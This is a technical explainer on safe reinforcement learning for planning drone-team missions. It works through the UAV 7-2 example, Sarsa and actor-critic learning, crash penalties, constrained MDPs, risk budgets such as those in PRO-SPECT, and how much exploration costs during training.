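# Safe reinforcement learning for mission planning with teams of drones

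## Background: how a drone team's mission is planned and how a learner would plan it

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. When several drones share a job, such as a search, a survey or a delivery round, mission planning means deciding which aircraft does which task, in what order, and whether each has enough fuel and time to finish and return. The usual tool is a planner, an algorithm that computes a plan from a given model of the mission and does not learn from experience. The alternative is a learner, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries actions, records the rewards that follow and shifts its choices toward the actions that have brought the highest rewards. A learner can correct for mistakes in the planner's model, but it finds out that an action is bad by taking it, and some bad actions end in a crash. Safe reinforcement learning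 for drone teams aims to correct for those mistakes without losing aircraft.

### Three levels of decision

A drone team needs decisions at three levels, made at very different rates. Task assignment matches drones to tasks and orders the tasks. A team might revise it every few minutes, or whenever a drone fails or a new task appears. Route planning turns "go from the base to the bridge" into a path around terrain, closed airspace and other aircraft. Flight control keeps the drone on that path by adjusting its motors many times a second. Task assignment is the main subject here. Routes and flight control matter mostly where they keep aircraft apart or disrupt the assignment.

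A task assignment can fail because it relies on a wrong estimate, even if the assignment method works correctly. Redding's (2011) MIT doctoral thesis, *Approximate Multi-Agent Planning in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, gives the example of cruise speed. A planner that assigns tasks needs an estimate of how fast each UAV flies, but wind, congestion and collision-avoidance manoeuvres all change the actual speed. A UAV that flies slower than estimated can reach its task after the time window has closed.

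### The UAV 7-2 mission

A small example mission makes the rest easier to follow. *Actor-Critic Policy Learning in Cooperative Planning* (Redding, Geramifard and colleagues, 2010) introduced it as "UAV 7-2" (seven nodes, two UAVs), and a longer paper, *Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture* (Geramifard, Redding and How), used it again.

The map has seven nodes connected by edges. Node 1 is the base, five nodes are targets that carry a reward, and one is only a place to fly through. Flying along an edge takes one time step and one unit of fuel. A UAV may also wait at a node, which burns one unit of fuel per step except at the base. One UAV starts with five units of fuel and the other with eight. The mission lasts eight time steps.

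| Reward | Chance of winning it on a visit | Time steps when a visit counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 200 | none marked (presumably certain) | 3 to 4 |
| 100 | 0.7 | any |
| 300 | 0.6 | any |

Geramifard and colleagues print these values as labels on a map, so the pairing above follows the order of the labels. The five rewards add up to 800 points. The mission fails if either UAV runs out of fuel or is away from the base at the end of the eight steps, and the penalty for failure is also 800 points.

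The two UAVs face different risks. The one with five units of fuel can run out, because flying to a target two edges away and back leaves only one unit for waiting. The one with eight units cannot burn more than that in eight steps, so its risk is returning late.

A target counts as visited only after a UAV has won its reward, so a UAV that arrives at step 2 and gets nothing can wait there, using one unit of fuel, and try again at step 3. Two tries, each with a 0.5 chance of success, give a 0.75 chance of winning the reward. The chance also goes up if both UAVs reach a node together.

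*UAV Cooperative Control with Stochastic Risk Models* (Geramifard, Redding and colleagues, 2011) made the mission harder by giving each move a 5% chance of failing and lengthening the mission to ten steps. When a move fails, the UAV burns the fuel but stays where it is. Scores and crash rates from the two versions are not comparable, even though the map is the same.

### The mission as a Markov decision process

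A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model for a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Its one strong assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the team reached that state.

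For UAV 7-2 the state is a list of twelve numbers:

$$s = (l_1, f_1, l_2, f_2, v_1, \dots, v_7, t)$$

Here $l_i$ is the node where UAV $i$ is, $f_i$ is its remaining fuel, $v_j$ is 1 if the team has already collected at node $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is the time step. The mission starts at $(1, 5, 1, 8, 0, \dots, 0, 0)$. The Markov assumption requires the state to include fuel and time. Two moments that look identical on the map have very different futures if a UAV has four units of fuel left in one and one unit in the other.

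A single action assigns a destination to each of the two UAVs. In the original version, position, fuel and time change exactly as commanded, and transitions are random only when a UAV lands on a target. The reward at each step is the points won minus the fuel burned, with the 800-point penalty on failure.

A policy, written $\pi(s,a)$, gives the probability of taking each action in every state. Unlike a plan, which is a list of moves, it also covers undesired states, such as the one where the UAV is at the target and has earned no reward. The return is the sum of rewards over one mission, so a team that wins the 300 and the 200 and burns eleven units gets 489. Many problems also need a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, but Redding and colleagues note that it can be 1 when missions have a fixed length. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from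 taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The best policy takes the action with the highest value under that same policy in every state.

Even this small mission needs a very large table of $Q$ values. Each UAV can be at any of seven nodes. One has six possible fuel levels (0 to 5) and the other has nine. With $2^7 = 128$ patterns of visited nodes and eight time steps, there are about 2.7 million states. Each state has up to 49 joint actions, because each UAV has up to seven destinations, so there are about 133 million state-action pairs. This count is rough, since many of the pairs involve moves with no edge in the graph or never occur, but it agrees with the "more than 100 million" that Geramifard and colleagues report. They still solved the mission exactly in about a day with dynamic programming, which computes the value of every entry from the values of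 the states that can follow it.

Larger missions would take more than a day. A third UAV with eight units of fuel would multiply the size of the table by $7 \times 9 \times 7 = 441$. The same researchers also built a ten-node mission, still with two UAVs, which has about 9 billion state-action pairs, and they could not solve it exactly.

### How a learner fills in the table

Dynamic programming needs the transition probabilities. Sarsa, one of the two learners in the MIT experiments, does without them. The name spells out what it uses at each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After every step it compares the old entry with a slightly better informed estimate, and moves the entry part of the way:

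$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves a table entry. Suppose the entry for a move toward one of the 100-point targets is 200, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1. The UAV earns the 100 points and the two aircraft burn one unit each, so $r = 100 - 2 = 98$. If the entry for the next state and action is 150, then $\delta = 98 + 150 - 200 = 48$, and the original entry rises by $\alpha\delta = 4.8$ to 204.8.

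Now suppose the same entry, still at 200, is for a move that crashes the aircraft. Leaving fuel aside, $r = -800$ and nothing follows, so $\delta = -1000$ and the entry falls to 100. If the entries for the other moves in that state are below 100, Sarsa will pick the same move again. A second crash lowers the entry to 10, and only a third makes it negative, at −71.

The penalty also lowers the table entry for only the last move before the crash. The decision that caused the crash may have come two or three moves earlier, and its entry changes only as updates in later missions carry the lower value back one move at a time. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but it would also make the table's values swing each time the drone did or didn't receive a reward that comes half the time.

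A learner that always took the action with the highest value would never discover that another one is better, so it also needs to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. In the common epsilon-greedy method, the learner takes the action with the highest value with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Geramifard and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. The chance of getting through eight steps without a random draw is then $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, so 57% of eight-step missions contain at least one. The draw ignores fuel, so it is as likely to send a nearly empty UAV further out as to bring it home.

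Redding describes epsilon-greedy choice as simple to implement and suggests that exploration might go better if it could adjust to past experience. One way to get there is actor-critic learning, which keeps the policy in a table of its own. The actor stores a preference $\rho(s,a)$ for each action in each state and turns preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\rho(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{\rho(s,b)/\tau}}$$

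With two actions at preferences 2 and 0 and the "temperature" $\tau$ at 1, the actor picks the preferred action 88% of the time; at $\tau = 10$, it does so 55% of the time. The critic keeps the $Q$ table and updates it just as Sarsa does, and after each step the actor adds $\alpha Q(s,a)$ to the preference for the action taken. Because the preferences have their own table, a designer can write an existing plan into them before training starts. Sarsa has no place for such a plan because it derives its policy from its values. Keeping a separate table seems to slow learning, though, since Geramifard and colleagues saw Sarsa learn faster in their small test problem. They conjectured that this was because the actor has to learn its policy on top of the values.

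Either way, the size of the table is a problem. The UAV experiments allowed 100,000 steps of interaction, which can visit at most 100,000 of some 133 million entries, less than a tenth of a percent. The obvious remedy is to let similar states share what the learner has found out, but sharing can give some states the wrong value. Geramifard's 2012 thesis, *Practical Reinforcement Learning Using Representation Learning and Safe Exploration*, gives an example with one UAV that has three possible locations and three fuel levels, making nine states in all. A single weight for "fuel is low" covers three of these states, so it needs little data. But low fuel is harmless at the base, and the shared weight lowers the value of that state along with the dangerous ones. Adding a weight for "fuel is low and the UAV is at the base" corrects this, but the new weight covers only one state and needs its own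 data.

### Several aircraft, several learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act and learn in the same environment. Sarsa as described above instead treats the team as a single agent with one table, and each action is a pair of destinations. This requires a single place where every drone's position and fuel are available, and each added drone multiplies the size of the table.

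At the other extreme, each UAV runs its own learner and treats its team-mates as part of the environment. This keeps the tables small, but the environment keeps changing because the team-mates are learning too. For example, one UAV may learn that the 300-point target is usually still open at step 4. If the other UAV then learns to get there at step 3, the value in the first UAV's table is out of date.

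Centralised training with decentralised execution is the usual compromise. During training, which mostly happens in a simulator, the algorithm uses the positions, fuel levels and actions of all the UAVs. A typical design has one central critic that scores the joint action and a separate actor for each UAV, whose only inputs are what that UAV can sense or receive by radio. After training, the designer discards the critic and each UAV flies on its own actor, so the team doesn't depend on a central computer in flight. Training in a simulator avoids crashing real aircraft, but the simulator's accuracy limits how good the policies can be.

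With decentralised execution, aircraft may also have to act on different information, a difficulty that UAV 7-2 leaves out. Two aircraft may then head for the same target, or each may leave it to the other. Computing the best policies under such partial views is intractable for all but small problems. Geramifard and colleagues assume that the full state is always visible, so their results do not cover what happens when a radio link drops.

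### Why add a learner to a planner

A planner is fast because it solves a simplified version of the real problem. For UAV 7-2, the MIT researchers used the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), a distributed auction that assigns tasks among UAVs. CBBA requires a mission with no randomness, so they replaced each uncertain reward with its average. The target with a 0.6 probability of giving a reward of 300 became one that always gives 180.

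The resulting plan has no branch for a miss. CBBA was rerun at every step, which lets the team respond after a miss but not plan its fuel use in advance so that it has enough for a second try. Redding calls these the reactive and proactive approaches, and the proactive one needs the probabilities and far more computation. In 10,000 simulated missions, CBBA averaged a return of about 507, roughly 80% of the 635 that the exact solution showed was possible. That is a respectable result for a fast algorithm, given that the exact method took a day. But a planner that doesn't update its model should not improve with experience, so the shortfall would remain however many missions it flew.

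A planner with a simplified model can lose aircraft as well as points. In a smaller example from the same paper, a single UAV crosses a grid with forbidden cells, and wind pushes it into a neighbouring cell 30% of the time. A planner whose model leaves out wind picks the shortest path, which runs right beside the forbidden cells, and succeeds in 29% of missions. The best policy for the windy grid takes wider turns and succeeds in 80%. In slides for their 2011 paper, Geramifard and colleagues list other possible modelling errors: incorrect rules, objective functions that do not represent the real aim, and wrong values for quantities such as fuel burn or the probability of motor failure.

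Robust planners plan for the worst case. The MIT group criticizes them because they tend to be overly conservative and mostly make no use of what the aircraft observe in flight. A learner does use these observations, but Geramifard names three obstacles to learning with UAV teams: it needs a lot of data, there is little time for computation between decisions, and exploration can end in catastrophe. Redding and colleagues make the last point in a slide, writing that a learner "might crash the plane to learn".

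Between 2009 and 2013, MIT's Aerospace Controls Laboratory developed the form of combined planning and learning that matters here. *An Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture* (How, Choi and colleagues, 2009) began this work by proposing iCCA, a design that joins a planner, a learner and a check on performance. In two applications described in Redding's thesis, the learner only estimates a single quantity in the planner's model, cruise speed in one case and the probability of normal fuel burn in the other, and the planner still makes the plan.

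The 2010 paper with UAV 7-2 went further by letting the learner propose actions. From then on the group had to specify which proposals the drones could carry out. The later papers mostly change the conditions under which a system makes that decision, first with uncertain movement and then with a mission model that the system corrects as data come in. Other researchers are still building such combinations of planning and learning. *Integrating Symbolic RL Planning into a BDI-based Autonomous UAV Framework* (2025) joins reinforcement learning to a planner that works from explicit written rules about what each action requires and changes. The rationale is much the same as MIT's, that rule-based systems reason reliably but adapt poorly when conditions change.

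## Setting the safety limits: penalties, constraints and risk budgets

UAV 7-2 has two safety limits, on fuel and on the time of return, but real missions have more. In *Weighted Strategies to Guide a Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Multi-UAV Mission Planning*, Ramirez Atencia, Del Ser and Camacho (2024) used missions that Airbus engineers had specified, including one with 16 tasks, eight UAVs and three ground control stations. In a valid plan, every UAV has fuel left at all times and stays within its maximum flight time and range. It also keeps radio contact with its ground station, avoids no-fly areas, and stays clear of the ground and of other UAVs. Some tasks must also be timed relative to others, for example to start just after another ends.

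### Which limits belong in the assignment

These limits can be sorted by whether flight control could still prevent a breach once it became apparent. A UAV that is three edges from base with fuel for only two cannot get home however well it flies, so the planner has to enforce the fuel limit when it assigns tasks. Flight control can handle separation, because if two UAVs come close on routes that looked clear at assignment, a small turn at the right moment keeps them apart.

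| Limit | Where to enforce it | What to include in the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel to return | Assignment | Fuel for every leg, plus a reserve |
| Time windows | Assignment | Realistic flight times |
| Communication range | Assignment for task sites, route planning in between | Ground station positions and ranges |
| No-fly areas | Route planning | Length of each detour |
| Separation | Flight control | Delay from avoidance manoeuvres |

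A detour around a no-fly area burns fuel, so Ramirez Atencia and colleagues run a path-finding algorithm while they check an assignment, and count the real length of each route against the UAV's fuel and flight time.

A time window on a target is usually not a safety limit. In UAV 7-2, a UAV that reaches a target late loses only the reward, so the reward function already covers lateness. Only the deadline for returning to base is a safety limit there.

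In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish limits that must hold at every step, such as minimum separation, maximum speed and the boundary of the flying area, from limits on a running total, such as energy. They argue that penalties in the reward cannot guarantee a limit that must hold at every step, because the learner can accept a violation if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Their learner works on top of a fixed control layer that enforces basic physical limits.

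Even a strict limit can leave too little margin. The fuel rule of Ramirez Atencia and colleagues only requires planned fuel to stay above zero, so a plan passes even if a UAV lands with a nearly empty tank. To discourage such plans, they add a risk score from 0 to 100 that averages four factors: low fuel at the end, flight near the ground, lost radio coverage and UAVs flying close together. The average makes plans easy to rank, but it can give the same score to a plan that nearly empties one tank and a plan that briefly loses radio contact with several UAVs.

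### A penalty puts a price on a crash

The simplest way to express a safety limit is to subtract points when the team breaks it. For UAV 7-2, Geramifard and colleagues set the penalty to the sum of the target rewards, 800 points, to put safety ahead of visiting targets. This ensures that no failed mission ends with a positive return, though failures may still be frequent.

Take the 300-point target, where a visit succeeds with probability 0.6 and so is worth 180 points on average. If the visit adds a probability $p$ of losing a UAV, it raises the expected return as long as

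$$180 - 800p > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < \frac{180}{800} = 22.5\%.$$

A learner that maximises expected return will therefore accept up to 22.5% added crash risk for one attempt at this target.

This limit assumes that the UAV makes one attempt, that any crash comes after it, that the team has no other rewards left to win, and that fuel use carries no penalty. If the crash would come on the way to the target, the limit falls to 180/980, or 18.4%. If instead a crash after the attempt would end a mission in which the team still expected 200 points, the limit falls to 18%. A second attempt raises the chance of winning the reward to 0.84 and the limit to 31.5%. Operators would be very unlikely to accept any of these limits.

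The accepted risk also changes from target to target. With the same 800-point penalty, it is 6.25% for a 100-point target with a 0.5 chance of success and 25% for the 200-point target, where success is certain. It depends on the other targets on the map too. The rewards in the ten-node mission add up to 1,400 points, and Geramifard and colleagues again set the penalty to the sum. The accepted risk for the same 300-point target and aircraft is then only 12.9%.

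Whoever sets a penalty has to decide how many target points an aircraft is worth, then work out what risks that penalty would make acceptable. Keeping the accepted risk for the 300-point target at 1% would require a penalty of 18,000. The penalty in UAV 7-2 is also the same for a UAV that lands one step late and one that never comes back, though most owners would weigh these differently.

A very large penalty can stop a learner from learning anything useful. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated robot task called Ant-Circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the policies earned high rewards but far exceeded the safety limit, and with a coefficient of 5 they never learned to earn any reward. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that such tuning is generally hard because a coefficient has no meaning on its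 own and only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units. With several limits, the designer has to tune all the coefficients together.

### A constraint on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes the crash out of the reward and gives it a cost of its own. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular ways to write a safety limit. For a mission of $H$ steps, the problem is

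$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $c$ is the safety cost of a step, $\gamma_c$ is its discount factor and $d$ is the limit. Suppose a failure ends the mission, and $c$ is 1 on that step and 0 on all others. With $\gamma_c = 1$, the expected total cost then equals the failure rate, so $d = 0.05$ means that at most 5% of missions fail on average. The person who sets $d$ doesn't need to know what the targets are worth.

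The discount factor is worth checking, because many learning programs use a value below 1 by default. With $\gamma_c = 0.95$, a failure at step 8 counts as only 0.66 of a failure. If every failure were a late return at that step, a nominal limit of 5% would allow a crash rate of about 7.5%.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and maximise

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

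where $V_r$ is the expected return and $V_c$ the expected cost. For any fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, so a learner such as Sarsa can work on it. The multiplier acts as a penalty that the algorithm adjusts. After each batch of missions it estimates the cost, $\hat V_c$, and applies

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta(\hat V_c - d)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the crash rate is above the limit and falls when it is below.

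Suppose, for example, that a team has only two plans. The cautious plan earns 350 points and never crashes, while the bold plan earns 550 points before any penalty and crashes in 10% of missions. The crash limit is 5% of missions. With multiplier $\lambda$, the bold plan scores $550 - 0.1\lambda$, which beats 350 until $\lambda$ reaches 2,000. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\beta$ is 1,000, each batch of bold missions adds $1{,}000 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 50$, so $\lambda$ reaches 2,000 after 40 updates. After that, the learner alternates between the plans, and its crash rate averages 5%.

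The algorithm found the penalty of 2,000 without anyone guessing it. No fixed penalty would have achieved the same result. Below 2,000 the learner always picks the bold plan, above 2,000 it always picks the cautious one, and at exactly 2,000 the two plans score equally.

But the example also shows two weaknesses of an average. The best policy that satisfies the constraint is to toss a coin before each mission, which gives an average of 450 points and a 5% crash rate. Half of the missions then carry a 10% risk and the other half carry none. That may be fine for an insurer with a large fleet, but most operators would expect a "5% limit" to apply to the mission they are about to launch.

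The other weakness is that the limit doesn't hold during training. For the first 40 updates, the team flies the bold plan at twice the allowed crash rate. With 100 missions per update, that means about 400 crashes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that established methods for CMDPs generally don't guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning. This kind of training belongs in a simulator, and Peng and colleagues do train their learner offline.

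An average is even more misleading when the constrained quantity is fuel. Suppose a UAV carries eight units of fuel and the constraint limits expected use to seven. In 90% of missions the flight needs six units, but in the other 10% a headwind raises this to ten. The average need is 6.4 units, which satisfies the constraint, yet one mission in ten runs out of fuel. Peng and colleagues set a cumulative limit on energy, so use may fluctuate as long as its long-run expectation stays within the limit. This suits a radio's power budget, but a fuel limit must hold on every flight because the UAV has to be able to return.

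### A bound on the probability of failure

The alternative is to limit the probability that the mission ever enters a constrained state:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(\text{the mission enters a constrained state at some step}\big) \le \delta.$$

When the only cost is a crash that ends the mission, this is the same as the CMDP with $d = \delta$. The two differ when a UAV can break the limit for several steps and continue its mission. Suppose a UAV strays into a no-fly area in 2% of missions and takes four steps to leave it. The probability of a violation is 2%, but the expected number of violating steps is 0.08. The probability is never larger than the expected number, so a designer who needs a bound of 5% can limit the expected number to 0.05. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability is difficult to optimise directly, so most earlier work relies on approximations or assumptions, and they cite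 one study that limits the expected number instead. This substitution is conservative, and in this example it would reject the policy even though its 2% probability of violation is well within the 5% bound.

Some formulations go further and require the limit to hold with probability 1. For fuel, that would keep the whole team on the ground, because any UAV that takes off has some risk of running out. For example, in the version of UAV 7-2 where each move fails 5% of the time, a UAV one edge from base with three units of fuel left has a 1 in 8,000 chance of burning all three without moving.

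Mestres and colleagues extend an existing learning method to probability bounds. If the starting policy is safe, their theory keeps the policy close to the limit at every update, with high probability, provided that each update uses enough simulated missions. "Enough" can be a lot. Their formula requires at least

$$N \ge \frac{2B^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

missions per update, where $B$ bounds the size of the safety signal, $\epsilon$ is the sampling error and $\bar\delta$ is the allowed chance of a wrong estimate. For a 5% crash limit, an error of one percentage point and $\bar\delta = 0.001$, this comes to about 150,000 missions, and a second condition, on estimating how the policy's risk changes, can raise the number further. The allowed chance of error also adds up over training, so 100 updates leave a guarantee that holds with 90% probability. The researchers trained a policy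 in simulation and flew it on a small Crazyflie drone, which navigated between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that this practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

### A limit per action is not a limit per mission

A risk limit must also specify the period it covers. Geramifard and colleagues apply a limit to each action. Their risk check estimates the probability that the learner's proposed action, followed by the planner's own actions, leads to a constrained state. If the learner proposes another action at the next step, the full limit applies again, regardless of the risk already taken.

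If each of ten actions adds a 2% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that the mission fails is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\%.$$

Limiting each of the ten actions to a risk of about 0.5% would keep the mission risk at 5%. Dividing by ten works even if the risks are not independent, because the probability that something goes wrong is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. The 20% threshold in the MIT group's later adaptive experiment is also a limit on one action, so the mission risk can be far higher.

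The same arithmetic applies across missions. A team that flies 100 missions, each with a 1% risk of losing an aircraft, has a 63% chance of losing at least one. An operator who can accept one loss a year should use that annual limit to set the risk limit for each mission, and then for each action.

### Dividing a mission's risk among flights

Equal shares are easy to calculate but wasteful, since some parts of a mission are harder than others. *PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that divides the allowance unevenly. One UAV has to visit a set of points, and a ground vehicle carries and recharges it between flights, called tours. Travel times are random. The user sets $p_r$, the allowed probability that at least one tour in the mission exceeds the UAV's maximum flight time.

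For each possible tour, PRO-SPECT adds up the means and variances of the travel times and approximates the total with a normal distribution. If the mean is 540 seconds, the standard deviation 30 and the maximum 600, the UAV finishes in time with a probability of 97.7%. The ground vehicle must also reach the meeting point in time, so the planner multiplies the two probabilities to get the tour's chance of success, $p_i$. A plan with $m$ tours is acceptable if

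$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ge 1 - p_r.$$

PRO-SPECT can divide the risk allowance unequally between tours. It fixes the order of the points, then searches for the best way to cut the sequence into one tour, then two, and so on, stopping at the smallest number of tours that meets the limit. With four tours and a 10% allowance, equal shares would give each tour a risk of 2.6%. PRO-SPECT can give one difficult tour a risk of 6.5%, as long as the others have, say, 3%, 0.1% and 0.1%.

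Fowler and colleagues compared it with RSPECT, an earlier planner that keeps a fixed time margin on every tour. They generated ten random maps, each with 100 points to visit, and simulated each plan 1,000 times.

| Allowed mission risk | PRO-SPECT: missions failed | PRO-SPECT: mission time | RSPECT: missions failed | RSPECT: mission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 8,400 s | 0.13% | 9,000 s |
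| 10% | 0.61% | 8,200 s | 2.7% | 8,800 s |
| 20% | 0.61% | 8,200 s | 13% | 8,500 s |
| 50% | 11% | 8,100 s | 90% | 8,300 s |

PRO-SPECT stayed within every limit, usually by a wide margin. Raising the allowed risk $p_r$ from 10% to 20% changed neither the failure rate nor the mission time, probably because the planner can only add or remove whole tours. So $p_r$ sets an upper limit on risk, and the actual risk can be much lower.

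The 90% failure rate of RSPECT is weaker evidence against the planner than it seems. RSPECT has no risk setting, so Fowler and colleagues had to convert each risk allowance into a margin, and at 50% their formula gives no margin. At 1% and 10%, which are closer to what an operator might choose, RSPECT also stayed within the limit. It planned in about half a second, compared with roughly 50 minutes for PRO-SPECT, whose missions were about 7% shorter at those settings.

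PRO-SPECT can replan during the mission. To save time it usually recalculates only the next few tours and keeps the later ones, so it first sets aside the risk that the later tours need:

$$\tilde p_r = 1 - \frac{1-p_r}{\prod_{\text{later tours}} p_j}.$$

If the later tours have a combined 97% chance of success and the risk allowance for all tours together is 10%, the new tours may have a risk of up to 7.2%.

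The formula leaves out tours that the UAV has already flown, so the bound applies only to the rest of the mission. Suppose a mission has two tours, each with a 95% chance of success. After the first one succeeds, the formula allows a 10% risk on the second. Measured from take-off, the chance of success could then fall to $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$, which breaks the original 10% limit on risk. To keep that limit for the whole mission, the planner would have to count the first tour's risk as well and allow only 5.3% on the second. In the simulations, replanning made missions safer, with failure rates of 0 to 0.4% compared with 0.6 to 2% without it, so leaving out completed tours did no visible harm there.

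The assumption that travel times on different legs are independent is weaker, because wind often slows several legs together. This correlation increases the variance of the total travel time, which makes an overrun more likely than the planner calculates, although Fowler and colleagues expect the larger variance to keep their estimate conservative. Suppose the tour with a mean of 540 seconds has four legs, each with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. If the legs are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 30 seconds and the UAV overruns in 2.3% of cases. If they all speed up and slow down together, the standard deviation is 60 seconds and the UAV overruns in 16% of cases. The researchers ran ten trials in a more realistic simulator with correlated wind, and one failed. That matches the 10% limit, but one failure in ten trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of 40%.

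PRO-SPECT plans for a single UAV, and Fowler and colleagues leave fleets to future work. With two UAVs, a bound on the probability of any loss has a further drawback, because it treats losing both aircraft the same as losing one. If each has a 5% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one is 9.75% and the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If the same gust brings down both, the chance of losing at least one falls to 5%, but the chance of losing both rises to 5%. The expected number of aircraft lost is 0.1 in either case. An owner who could replace one UAV but not two would need a separate limit on the probability of losing both.

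## Estimating what exploration can cost before training starts

A limit on the finished policy does not cover the many missions that the team flies during training. In UAV 7-2, the MIT group's learners had 100,000 steps of practice, which is at least 12,500 missions of eight steps. If 1% of those missions ended in a crash, training would destroy 125 aircraft. The actual crash rate can be far higher. In the harder version of the mission, Sarsa still crashed about 90% of the time after 100,000 steps. At that rate, 10,000 missions of ten steps would destroy about 9,000 aircraft.

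Those crashes happened in simulation. Anyone who plans to train a learner on real drones needs a similar estimate beforehand, and making one requires knowing how exploration causes crashes.

### How exploration loses an aircraft

The simplest way exploration adds risk is through a random action next to a danger area. GridWorld-1, the windy grid from the MIT papers, shows how much this adds to the existing risk. The UAV flies from the top-left corner of a ten-by-seven grid to the bottom-right, moving in any of four directions. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it into a random free neighbouring cell. The UAV earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 point for entering a forbidden cell, and loses 0.001 points for every other move.

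In a cell with four open neighbours, one of them forbidden, wind alone pushes the UAV into the forbidden one on 0.3 × 1/4 = 7.5% of moves. A learner that explores 10% of the time also steers towards it on 2.5% of moves, which raises the risk per move to 9.25%. Over ten such cells, exploration raises the chance of a crash from 54% to 62%, so most of the danger here comes from the route.

The wind-blind planner, whose policy Geramifard and colleagues computed by dynamic programming, takes that kind of route. Its success rate is 29%, which means an average chance of failure of up to 8% per move over the fifteen or more moves of the crossing. The optimal policy succeeds 80% of the time, which means at most 1.5% per move. The researchers also report that the value of the starting cell roughly triples from the wind-blind policy to the optimal one. This matches the success rates better than the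 rewards, since the expected reward would go from about −0.42 to +0.60 if every failure were a crash.

Even the optimal policy under these rewards fails one time in five. If a crossing takes about 20 steps, the 10,000 steps of training on this grid make 500 missions, and a learner that flew the optimal policy from the start would still lose about 100 UAVs. The operator then has to decide whether to fly at all. If cancelling the mission scores zero, a crash penalty above 4 points would make this policy worse than staying on the ground, because at a penalty of 4 its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

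Some exploration is deliberate. Geramifard and colleagues warn that a learner might send a UAV with little fuel to a remote location just to find out what happens. Many exploration methods encourage this. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes R-MAX, which adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every move whose outcome is not yet well known. Because fuel is part of the state, a learner that has visited a target many times with four units left has no data on visiting it with one unit left. The bonus therefore encourages the learner to send the UAV there with one unit left.

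Sarsa can behave this way without any bonus. If its table starts at zero, a move that uses two units and earns no reward gets a negative entry. Untried moves, some of them fatal, still have entries of zero, so they rank higher.

### Points of no return

A UAV can have too little fuel to return to base well before it crashes. Its spare fuel is the fuel in its tank minus the number of edges back to base, and it cannot return once this is negative. Flying one edge further out lowers spare fuel by two, because the UAV burns one unit and its return trip gets one edge longer. Waiting lowers it by one, and flying back toward base leaves it unchanged.

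A UAV takes off with five units of fuel and flies straight out. After one edge, it has three units more than it needs to return, and after two edges, it has one more. After three edges, it is one unit short, with two left and three needed. It can stay in the air for two more steps, but it cannot get home. The same calculation works for the deadline, with time steps in place of fuel.

This is very hard to learn from crashes. Suppose the table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, the UAV repeats the same flight, and only the 800-point penalty counts. The first crash lowers the entry for the fifth and last move to −80. The second mission carries a tenth of that back to the fourth move, lowering its entry to −8. The entry for the third move, the fatal mistake, does not change until the third mission, when it falls to only −0.8 and a third aircraft is lost.

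If moves can fail, the boundary is less sharp. With a 5% chance of failure per move, a UAV two edges from home with two units left gets back 90% of the time, and one extra unit raises this to 99%.

### Several UAVs exploring at once

If each of $N$ UAVs runs its own learner and acts randomly with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them acts randomly in a given step is

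$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

| UAVs | At least one random action in a step, $\varepsilon$ = 10% | At least one in eight steps | $\varepsilon$ that keeps the team at 10% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 98.5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.98% | 1.0% |

These figures count every random draw, including those that happen to match the preferred action. The last column shows the effect of holding the team's total exploration steady. With ten UAVs, each explores about a tenth as often, so it needs roughly ten times as many missions to gather the same experience.

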